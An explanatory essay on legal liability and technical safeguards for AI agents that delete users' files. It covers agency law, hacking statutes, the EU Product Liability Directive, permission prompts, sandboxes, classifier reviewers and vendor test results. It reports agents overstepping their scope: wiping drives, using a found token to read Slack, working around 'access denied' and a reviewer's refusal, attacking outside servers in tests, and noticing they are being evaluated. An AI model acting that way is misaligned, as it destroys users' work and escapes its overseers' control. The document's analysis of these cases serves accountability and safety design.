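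A general permission to delete creates more doubt about what the user allowed. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user reports telling the company's coding agent, Codex, to delete the unnecessary files in a project folder. By the user's account, which nobody else has confirmed, Codex deleted about 700 gigabytes across the whole drive. The word "unnecessary" gave the agent some room to judge which project files to remove, and the user might have no complaint if it chose poorly among them, but the instruction gave it no authority over the rest of the drive.

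Many agents ask the user to approve a command before running it. Whether the maker can rely on that approval as a defense depends on what the user understood. If the developer had approved a script called "remove old mirror", he would have approved removing the mirror, not an effect hidden in the code. A federal appeals court read a permission to delete in a similar way in *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006). An employee's contract let him "return or destroy" the data on his work laptop when he left, and he wiped it with a secure-erasure program. The court thought it unlikely that the parties had meant the clause to cover data the employer had no other copy of.

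### Where the analogy with a human agent fails

Agency law offers a good test of what a user permitted, but it assumes the agent is a person. A comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. It treats a malfunction like one in any other tool, even if neither the user nor the designer foresaw it.

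The law therefore loses much of its practical force. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent agrees to act under the principal's control and can face financial or criminal penalties for misbehaving. In their courier example, the agent owes the principal $50. An AI agent has no money, so the user cannot recover anything from it under the rule that agents pay for exceeding their authority.

The test of what the agent "reasonably understands" also needs adapting. With a human agent, a court can ask what the person believed and whether the belief was reasonable. It is doubtful that a model has a comparable belief when it generates a deletion script. A court could instead ask how a competent programmer would have understood the instruction, and whether such a programmer would have checked for junctions. This is workable, but the court would then be judging the quality of a product rather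 than the agent's state of mind.

Principals usually keep agents in line by giving them incentives, watching their work and penalising misconduct. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts that these methods will work well for software that acts very fast and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. In the September case, the script deleted about 540 files a second, so a developer who noticed something odd after ten seconds would already have lost thousands of files. To prevent the loss, the developer would have had to check the script before it started.

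Riedl and Desai thought that alignment training, which adjusts a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, made it increasingly unlikely that an agent would adopt a plan that openly harmed its user. But they warned that an agent may exceed its implied authority by accident if it does not understand the consequences of an action. The deletions of 2026 fit that warning. None of the plans was openly harmful, and removing an old test copy is routine work.

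The user can therefore rely on the law of agency to show that they did not authorise the loss. To get compensation, they have to claim against whoever made or supplied the agent, under other parts of the law.

### Why hacking law misses accidents

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon used against Perplexity, also punishes damage to computers. Erasing 48,000 files easily meets the Act's definition of damage, but the other elements of its three damage offences are harder to establish.

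The most serious offense is knowingly sending a program or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorization. Another is intentionally entering a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage. The last requires the same intentional, unauthorized entry, but makes the intruder liable for any resulting damage and loss, even if accidental.

So the statute covers accidental damage only if an intruder causes it. It also covers people who are allowed to use the system if they intend to cause harm. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an IT manager had deleted hundreds of his employer's backup files before resigning. He argued that he could not have acted without authorization, because deleting files was part of his job. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that he needed permission for the particular act of damage and did not have it.

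*Thomas* helps the September developer on one point, because it separates permission to use a system from permission to damage it. But he had let the agent in, which rules out the two offences that require unauthorised entry. The remaining offence requires intentional damage, and neither he nor anyone at Anthropic wanted the files deleted. The statute therefore covers damage by a careless intruder or a malicious insider, but not by a careless insider, which is the position of an agent that wipes the wrong folder.

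A civil suit under the statute would fail for the same reason, and the German offence of data alteration also requires intent. Requiring intent is sensible in criminal law, since a repair technician who wipes a customer's disk by mistake should not face prison. But it leaves the owner of the files to rely on liability for carelessness or for defective products.

Civil courts have already dealt with damage done by someone who had been let in. In 2008 Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a case about a twelve-year-old who had tried to install a game on an engineering firm's computer and destroyed its data. The court accepted that the cost of reconstructing lost data can be recoverable damage. A claim against the maker of an agent is harder to prove than one against the child. The user would have to show that the company was careless, and it may be impossible to trace one bad command to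 a particular decision in the design or training of the model.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), a manufacturer has to pay if its product was defective and the defect caused damage of a kind the directive covers, without any need to prove carelessness. The directive replaces one from 1985, under which it was never entirely clear whether software counted as a product.

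The new directive settles whether software counts as a product by listing it in the definition. Its recitals mention AI systems and include software whether it runs on the customer's device or reaches the customer through the cloud, which matters for an agent whose model runs on the maker's servers. The directive excludes free and open-source software unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a commercial activity.

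It also recognises the destruction or corruption of data as damage in its own right. The recitals give the example of files deleted from a hard drive, and include the cost of recovering them in the loss. But it excludes data used for professional purposes. The recitals extend this exclusion to data used both privately and professionally, because the legislators feared too many lawsuits.

For physical property, the exclusion is narrower and covers only things that people use exclusively for work. A teacher who prepares lessons and watches films on the same laptop can therefore claim for the laptop if a defective desk lamp starts a fire that destroys it. But the teacher cannot claim for lesson plans that a defective agent deletes from the laptop, even if the plans also contain private notes.

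The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so none of the deletions described above could fall under it, even if they had all happened in Europe. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, and a claimant sues under the national statute. An older agent can come under the new rules if an update substantially modifies it, because the recitals treat the modified software as newly available from the date of that update. Makers update their agents often, so there will probably be disputes about which updates are substantial.

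#### What makes an agent defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Someone who asks an agent for new page numbers in a syllabus is surely entitled to expect that it will not delete the syllabus.

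Under the recitals, warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. These limits would matter if a maker argued that everybody knows language models make mistakes and that its product carried a warning saying so. The warning would still count as part of the product's presentation.

A harder objection is that an agent that destroys the wrong folder once in 100,000 jobs may be more careful than most human assistants. Nobody has yet established how often agents delete files by mistake, because the public cases come from people who chose to report a disaster. A court could still distinguish a rare lapse of judgement from a missing precaution. An agent that can erase a home directory without any check might be defective even if it seldom does so, just as a saw without a guard is defective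 though most users are never injured.

The directive makes such a claim easier to prove. If the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the record of the agent's commands. The court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. It must also presume one if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but would face excessive difficulty in proving it because the technology is so complex.

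Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although member states may limit this defence. It should not help much with mistaken deletions, because users have been reporting them publicly since 2025. Even if an attacker used prompt injection to make a defective agent delete somebody's files, the manufacturer would still have to pay the victim in full, though it could try to recover the money from the attacker.

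### Lecture notes and family photographs

Suppose Baude's accident happens in 2027 to a law professor in Ghent, with an agent released that spring. The professor meets the requirement that a claimant be a natural person, and the agent is a product. But the claim fails because the notes and the syllabus are for teaching, which makes them professional data. It would fail even if the professor also used the notes to write a history book as a hobby.

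The university would have no claim either if it had used the agent on its own server, because it is not a natural person. For the same reason, TV4 would have no claim for its lost season. The September developer would be excluded if he builds such software for a living, but might not be if he wrote the program to analyse options as a hobby.

The professor's case has a further problem if Dropbox still has the files. According to the directive's recitals, the destruction of data doesn't automatically cause a material loss if the victim can get the data back at no cost, for instance from a backup. An afternoon spent retrieving documents is not the kind of loss the directive covers.

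A family that loses its photographs has a much better claim. An agent told to remove only temporary files might delete the only copy of 15 years of pictures from a home computer. The pictures are private data, and the agent would have ignored an express limit during ordinary use of the product. If a specialist can recover them for €900, the manufacturer owes the full amount, because the new directive, unlike the old one, does not exclude the first €500 of property damage.

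The family may get less money if the pictures are lost for good than if someone can recover them. The directive requires compensation for material losses, but old holiday snapshots have no market price. It covers non-material losses, such as grief over losing the only pictures of a dead grandparent, only as far as national law allows. German law generally grants money for such losses only where a statute provides for it, and the Civil Code's list concerns injuries to the person, for example to health or freedom. French courts compensate emotional harm more readily, so a family could receive far more in France than in Germany for the same deletion.

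The German IT-system right is unlikely to offer a way around this. German courts award money for serious violations of the general right of personality, but they usually do so only for grave misconduct, and the family had invited the agent in.

Archives that mix personal and professional files would cause the most trouble. If one parent is a wedding photographer who has put some of the family pictures on a business website, the manufacturer will argue that those pictures serve a professional purpose. A court could hardly extend that argument to the whole archive without defeating the directive's aim, so it would have to separate the professional pictures from the personal ones. When an agent deletes an entire home directory, almost every claim will require this sorting.

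### What the maker's terms allow

Professional users and people outside the EU depend more on the contract. The US terms that OpenAI published in December 2024 limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. A customer who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, however valuable the deleted files were. Anthropic's consumer terms have contained a similar cap.

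Such clauses have a reasonable justification. The company does not know what is on the customer's disk and charges everyone the same price. If it had to insure every file at full value, people with little to lose would pay more to protect people with valuable data and no backups. Customers know what their files are worth and can back them up cheaply.

But the customer cannot control how the agent was built. Only the maker can decide, for example, whether deleted files go to a recycle bin by default. A cap of $240 gives the maker little financial reason to add that protection, although bad publicity may give it another reason.

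American courts often enforce these caps, unless they find a term so one-sided that it is unconscionable. European law restricts them more. Under the new directive, a manufacturer cannot exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so the cap would not limit the family's claim for its photographs. In other cases, German law voids standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence. A human contractor who ran an untested deletion script on a customer's only copy might be grossly negligent, but if an AI agent ran it, a court would have to find the gross negligence in the company's own conduct.

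The EU directive does not cover Britain, but section 46 of Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 fits these accidents closely. It applies when digital content that a trader supplied damages a consumer's device or other digital content. If reasonable care and skill would have prevented the damage, the trader must repair it or pay compensation. A court would still have to decide whether an agent that works mainly on the maker's servers counts as digital content or as a service, and the consumer would have to show a lack of care.

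### Should users just keep backups?

The September post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days, according to InternetUA, and most of the criticism fell on the developer. Commenters said he had ignored a basic rule of programming by working without an up-to-date copy on a remote service such as GitHub.

This is sound practical advice. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it. Baude's experience was a nuisance instead of a catastrophe because Dropbox still had his files. The developer's Git history did not give him the same protection because it was on the disk the script was deleting from, in a folder the script could reach.

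The objection is weaker as an argument about responsibility. A homeowner without fire insurance has been imprudent, but that does not excuse the electrician who burned the house down. Not all the users in these cases were careless, either. The August user lost a profile folder while asking for a backup, and the Swedish producers had a backup system that failed. Ordinary households also cannot be expected to follow a professional programmer's routine, and the makers of office agents sell to those households.

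Under the directive, a court may reduce the manufacturer's liability, or reject the claim, if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. German law has a similar general rule, and courts have applied it strictly to firms. In 2003 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused compensation to a business that had lost data after work on its server, because it considered regular backups essential for any company. Courts would probably hold a family to a lower standard, unless the family had ignored a plain instruction from the agent to copy their pictures first.

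The option of backing up files therefore limits what makers owe. A user with a backup usually loses little and so has little to claim, and a court may reduce the claim of a user who didn't make one. The maker is fully liable only to users whose backups failed through no fault of their own, or who lost private files that nobody could reasonably have expected them to copy.

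## Permission systems: how an agent's reach is limited in practice

A permission system is meant to prevent an agent from deleting the wrong files, whereas a backup only limits the loss afterward. Claude Code's permission system is a good one to study because Anthropic documents it in detail. Anthropic stresses that the harness (the program that carries out the model's tool calls), rather than the model, enforces the permission rules. Instructions and training influence which actions the model attempts, but they don't change which ones Claude Code allows.

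Suppose a user starts the agent in a project folder and types "clear out the temporary files". The folder and its subfolders contain several hundred .tmp files. One subfolder, called "cache", is really a link to an archive of client records elsewhere on the disk. The agent could use a one-line command that finds and deletes every .tmp file. This command normally doesn't follow links, so the archive would be safe. Or the agent could write a script that empties every folder with a name like "temp" or "cache". If the script followed links, as the one in the September deletion did, it would empty the archive.

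### Asking before every action

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings for how much the agent may do without asking. In Manual mode, Claude Code reads files in the project folder freely but asks for approval before most edits, commands and network connections. The user sees the proposed command and can approve it once, approve it and similar commands in future, or refuse.

For the one-line deletion, the prompt would show `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`. A programmer can tell that this deletes everything ending in .tmp in the current folder and all its subfolders. The command doesn't list the files, so the user still has to trust that none of them matters. If the agent chooses the script instead, the user gets one prompt before the agent creates it and another before the agent runs it. The second prompt may show only `python clean.py`, so the user has to notice the problem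 with links while reading the script.

Users can also write rules that decide in advance how some actions are handled. An allow rule lets matching actions run, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule always brings up a prompt. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule that allows every `find` command doesn't cover one that deletes files, so the user would still see the prompt for the .tmp files every time. But a rule that allows every Python command would let the cleaning script run without a prompt.

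When the agent names a path that runs through a link, including a Windows junction, Claude Code checks both the path and its actual destination. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. In acceptEdits mode, the agent may delete files inside the project folder without asking. If it tried to delete a named file in "cache", the user would still see a prompt, because the file is actually outside the folder. This check doesn't cover the script, which opens the files itself once Claude Code has let it start. Anthropic says its file rules don't extend to such scripts and recommends a sandbox for them.

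No allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the home directory, the whole disk or the project folder. That includes the kind of command that wiped a home directory in November 2025. If the agent is working unattended in a terminal, Claude Code waits two minutes for the user to answer and then refuses to run the command.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

Users approved 93% of permission requests in the usage data reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole jobs, which suggests that they can be critical, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

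Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

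Anthropic published the result while making an alternative to permission prompts the default. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and people may well be more careful with their own work. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

Anthropic calls the decline over a session approval fatigue. It happens partly because someone who has approved fifty commands without harm has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a developer who answers a hundred a day will see a dangerous one about once every two working weeks, but careful reading takes time at every prompt. The prompts also arrive while the developer is thinking about something else.

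Some users could not judge permission prompts even with full attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a command almost identical to the one for the .tmp files as an example of what an office worker shouldn't have to assess.

Many users remove the prompts instead. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow everything in a language such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". The cleaning script would run on all those machines without a prompt.

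### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox limits an agent even when nobody is watching. The user sets the boundary once, and the operating system applies it to every command and every program a command starts. Anthropic says that commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and that connecting to a new network address needs approval.

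In the sandbox's usual mode, the agent deletes the .tmp files in the project folder without a prompt. It can also run the script, but when the script follows the link to the archive, the operating system should block the deletion because the real files are outside the boundary. If "cache" pointed to another folder inside the project, nothing would stop the script, since the sandbox doesn't protect the project from the agent working on it. After a failure, the agent may propose to run the command again outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, this triggers a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed, and an attentive user might question why deleting temporary files requires access outside the project.

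Anthropic reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, but it doesn't give the number of users, the period or the method. The sandbox is off by default. Claude Code doesn't offer it on native Windows, and the September deletion went through Windows junctions.

By contrast, OpenAI's Codex runs locally in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox typically covers the current workspace and has network access turned off. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask the user for permission, usually when it needs to leave the sandbox. Given the same request, Codex would therefore probably not ask about the .tmp files, whereas Claude Code in Manual mode would. Both would face an obstacle at the archive, provided the Claude Code user had turned on its sandbox.

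Anthropic's Claude Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system. Inside it, the agent can see only the folders the user has chosen, so a link to anything outside them does not work. The user can also share a folder in a mode that permits reading and writing but not deleting. The agent could then edit a report in that folder but could not delete even a temporary file.

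These limits mostly restrict what an agent can change. Claude Code's sandbox leaves most files on the disk readable unless the user restricts reading, and Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* notes that isolation doesn't change what the agent sends to the model. A sandbox can therefore preserve integrity in the security sense while the agent sends the contents of a private folder to the company's servers.

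### Treating the agent as another user

Operating systems have long given each person who shares a computer a separate account. On a family computer, a child's account usually can't open a parent's documents. If an agent runs under its owner's account, its actions look like the owner's. Microsoft applied separate accounts to agents in a preview of Windows 11 in late 2025. In Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent Copilot Actions has its own account and works in a separate Windows session alongside the user's. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes an identifier for the agent, different from the user's, that lets an administrator trace every action the agent took.

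According to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 Agents Malware* (2025), the feature was off by default, and the agent account could not have more rights than the user who enabled the feature. The account could access six personal folders, including Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures, but not the rest of the user's profile. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) reports that Windows asks the user before an agent accesses these folders.

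Windows keeps a user's temporary files in the profile's application data, which the agent account can't enter, so the agent would leave most of them alone and might go through Downloads instead. If a folder the agent can use contained a link to the client archive, Windows would check whether the agent's account had rights to the archive itself. An archive elsewhere in the user's profile would therefore be safe. But *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, a forum page that reproduces Microsoft's text, notes that agent accounts can use any folder open to all authenticated users, so an archive in such a folder would have no protection.

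A separate account protects against mistakes as well as attacks, and it leaves a clear record of whether the user or the agent deleted a file. But an agent needs the user's files to be useful, and the six folders are where people keep the things they would most hate to lose. A separate account doesn't protect a syllabus in Documents from an agent with write access to that folder.

### Limited keys and an undo button

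Many agents can reach online accounts as well as files, because they hold tokens for those accounts. A developer's token for GitHub, a service that stores software projects, may open every project the developer has. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a cloud version of Claude Code that never holds this token. The agent gets a weaker credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox checks both that credential and the action the agent is attempting before attaching the real token. The proxy can confirm that the agent is changing only the branch (a separate line of work within a project) that it has been working on. If the agent decided that old branches counted as temporary too and tried to delete them, the proxy should block the deletion.

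A token can also have a time limit. Cowork's virtual machine receives one for a single session, and the user can have it revoked without losing their own access. An agent that misread an instruction on Monday would then no longer have that token on Friday.

Claude Code also takes snapshots, called checkpoints, that let the user return to an earlier state. It saves one before each message from the user and keeps the hundred most recent in a session. These are almost useless for the request about temporary files because, as Anthropic explains, they record only changes that the agent makes with its editing tools, not files that a shell command changes or deletes. Claude Code also skips linked files when it restores a checkpoint. The user could use a checkpoint to undo a bad edit to a paragraph, but not to recover the deleted .tmp files or the lost archive.

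### A second model as judge

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026 and has since extended it to the others. In this mode, another model, called the classifier, takes over most of the user's role in approving actions. Rules still apply first, except very broad ones, such as a rule allowing every Python command. Read-only actions and ordinary edits in the project folder go ahead, and almost everything else goes to the classifier.

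In the design Anthropic describes, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain a prompt injection. A quick check errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

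By default, the classifier should block the agent from clearing the computer's shared temporary folder by pattern or age, since other programs may still need those files. The outcome is less certain in the project folder. Auto mode generally allows local file operations there, and the user asked for a deletion, but another default rule blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The classifier might require the agent to name the files.

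The link is harder for the classifier to catch. Anthropic tells the classifier to judge what a script does and not just the command that starts it, so it might detect that the script doesn't check for links. But it can't tell that "cache" is a link, because the folder listing is among the results Anthropic withholds from it. The September developer's order to leave the original files alone would also have counted as a limit, which the classifier enforces until the user lifts it, but a script that appears to delete only copies doesn't obviously cross that limit.

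Codex's reviewer has a narrower role, judging only requests to leave the sandbox, so it would not review a deletion inside the project folder. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. In three of the denials, Codex had to stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report roughly 200 times fewer stops than with manual approval.

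Both companies have measured how often their judges go wrong.

| Judge | What it had to judge | Result | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real oversteps by agents at Anthropic | Let 17% through | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocked 0.4% of harmless calls | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | Let 11% through | Anthropic |
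| Codex | Artificial examples of an agent overstepping | Let 9.7% through | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox, which users had approved | Denied 0.9% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 17% figure is the most realistic measure of missed oversteps, because the agent attempted those actions during ordinary work. But it is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The Codex reviewer's lower figure doesn't show that it is the better reviewer, since the artificial examples it was tested on may be easier. Its denials of requests that users approved aren't necessarily mistakes, because some of those users may not have read the requests.

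Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, using another model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

On this evidence, the classifier is better than a tired user but may be worse than a careful one. Anthropic acknowledges this and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

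### What a click on "allow" shows

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but did not say it could forcibly overwrite the project's history. A court would face the same difficulty in deciding what a user agreed to by clicking.

A click on a permission prompt shows that somebody at the keyboard let a particular command run. If the command was to delete one named folder and the prompt was the first of the morning, the click is fairly good evidence that the user agreed to the deletion. Approving `python clean.py` after fifty other prompts shows little more than that the user wanted the work to continue.

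Standing permission is more ambiguous. Someone who chooses "don't ask again" approves a type of command before seeing most of the commands it will cover. Someone who switches off all prompts in Claude Code first sees a warning with an option to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. Accepting is a deliberate choice to take a risk, but it isn't agreement to the loss of any particular file. A user who starts in auto mode because it is the default may not have clicked anything, and under the EU rule on device access, inaction is not consent.

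One can argue that a user who grants an agent broad standing permissions still has the control that the German IT-system right requires. People often exercise control through general instructions, as a shop owner does when she lets an assistant order stock for a month without asking. The user of an agent can also change the mode, add a deny rule or stop the program. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they still supervise it, but in a different way. A laptop owner doesn't lose the right's protection by using a weak password, so it would be strange for a user to lose it by choosing a convenient setting.

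The opposite view is that control requires more than having once had a choice. Users can only intervene if they understand what is happening in time to stop it. A script can delete thousands of files before anyone reacts, and an office worker may not understand the command even with an hour to study it. The alternative to broad permission is a stream of prompts that hardly anyone can read carefully for long, so choosing broad permission may not be a very free choice. In auto mode, the maker also writes the judge's default rules and can switch the mode off from its own servers, so the user shares control with a company and never sees most of its decisions.

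The court has not had to decide this, but the two views are easier to reconcile than they look. The German test is based on the control a user can legitimately expect, not on how closely they watch the machine. An owner who chose "don't ask again" can still expect strangers and the police to stay out. If an intelligence service secretly took over the agent, it could hardly argue that the owner had given up control of the laptop by accepting a broad setting. So a user who grants standing permission should still keep the right.

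The maker of the agent, by contrast, wants to use the click to show that the user agreed to what happened. For that purpose, doubts about whether the user paid attention to the prompt and understood it matter a great deal. A user who let the agent reach the client archive did not thereby agree to lose it, and the maker's argument is even weaker if its own data show that people rarely read such prompts.

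Some designs leave better evidence of what the user agreed to. A user who shares one folder but withholds the right to delete, or who approves a written plan listing the folders to be emptied, has made a decision they can understand without reading code. A log of the exact text of each prompt, and of how many prompts the user had already answered that day, would also help a court decide how much weight to give a click.

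## Training agents to stay within what they were allowed to do

A permission system blocks some of the actions a model proposes, and training is supposed to make the model propose fewer bad ones. Training matters most where permissions are broad. If an agent may delete anything in a project folder, only the model's judgement keeps it from deleting files the user didn't mean it to delete.

### The written norms

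OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a description of how their models should behave and train the models on it. The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists misread instructions among the risks to control. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The model should therefore consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when it needs to.

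For long jobs, the Spec requires an agreed scope of autonomy. The scope covers which intermediate goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, when it must stop and ask, and when the work must end. A user can set it by approving a plan, or it can follow from the ordinary purpose of a product such as a coding assistant. The model should also prefer reversible methods, such as backing up a file before editing it. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects the model to fill in missing details rather than wait for complete instructions, "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

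Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, relies more on general judgement. It asks Claude to act like a conscientious professional, who stays within what they have been asked and authorised to do and responsibly handles the access they are given. Because waiting for an answer can waste hours on a long task, it suggests that Claude make reversible choices and keep working in the meantime. It asks for special caution before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worthwhile. If Claude can't do a job within the limits, it should report that instead of getting around a safeguard.

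These norms resemble implied authority in agency law. They don't themselves give users any rights, but a European claimant could still use them, because whether a product is defective depends partly on how the manufacturer presents it. A company that publicly describes an agent as cautious about deletion raises the level of safety its customers are entitled to expect.

### Teaching a coding agent to leave the user's work alone

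OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the job. Suppose an agent is rewriting a program while the user corrects a few lines in the same file. The agent finds text it didn't write, treats it as an error, and restores its own version, erasing the user's correction.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025) describes a remedy. A system card is a safety report that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI trained its coding model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI then built a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions, with 1 as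 the best possible score.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Undid its own changes perfectly | Preserved the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
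| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The biggest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained it with the same kind of simulated user, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company also added instructions to its command-line program telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing, so some of the gain may come from the instructions rather than training. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, welcomed the score but pointed out that the model still failed to avoid the damage in 12% of cases. The test is built around conflicts that most jobs never produce, so 12% isn't an everyday failure rate.

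The last two columns come from a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own work after a long job without undoing the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor on the first test but worse on both parts of this one. A model can evidently learn to leave edits in place without learning to tell whose edits they are. OpenAI then trained its agents on this skill too, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the scores were much higher but still only slightly above one half.

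For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI dropped the extra cautionary prompts and relied on training. Its main version, Sol, scored 0.83 on avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in the same round. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also gives a combined score for completing a difficult task correctly without overwriting anything it shouldn't, and both models got 0.44. The combined score is more informative because an agent that does nothing would avoid every overwrite. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that, after the release, models in Sol's family erased some users' home directories when the sandbox was off.

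### Tests of scope

An agent can also exceed its permission without deleting anything, for instance by using a password it happens to find. OpenAI tested more of these cases for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include the following.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Took a destructive action in simulated office work | 2.9% | 0.0% |
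| Made an unauthorised transaction in simulated office work | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after a warning such as "access denied" | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a server outside its target during a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |

The office tests used ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files to invite mistakes, though every task could be completed safely. OpenAI built the hacking test after earlier models seriously misbehaved while working on hacking exercises, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI hid the answer on a second server that was easier to break into than the assigned target. Astra never attacked that server, but it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time.

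In the office tests, a written policy on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% and its destructive actions to zero. Astra's rate of bad outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, presumably because it already behaved much as the policy required.

OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both models redo the last step with simulated tools. An automatic monitor checked for conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one of Astra's, a user had asked why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read messages on the workplace chat service Slack. The monitor flagged Astra less often than Sol overall, but more often for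 searching for login details.

Astra's reasoning showed that it recognised it was being tested in 9.6% of its attempts, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded those cases, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness of the test doesn't obviously explain the difference.

Britain's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result, which OpenAI published in the same card. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra targeted outside systems in 60 of 499 runs, for example by submitting malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated message. The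 institute doesn't know how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected its behavior.

So written limits work much better than implied ones, at least for this model. That is a problem for ordinary users, who leave most limits unstated. OpenAI has kept the reviewer, warning and hacking tests for newer models, including the model covered by its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

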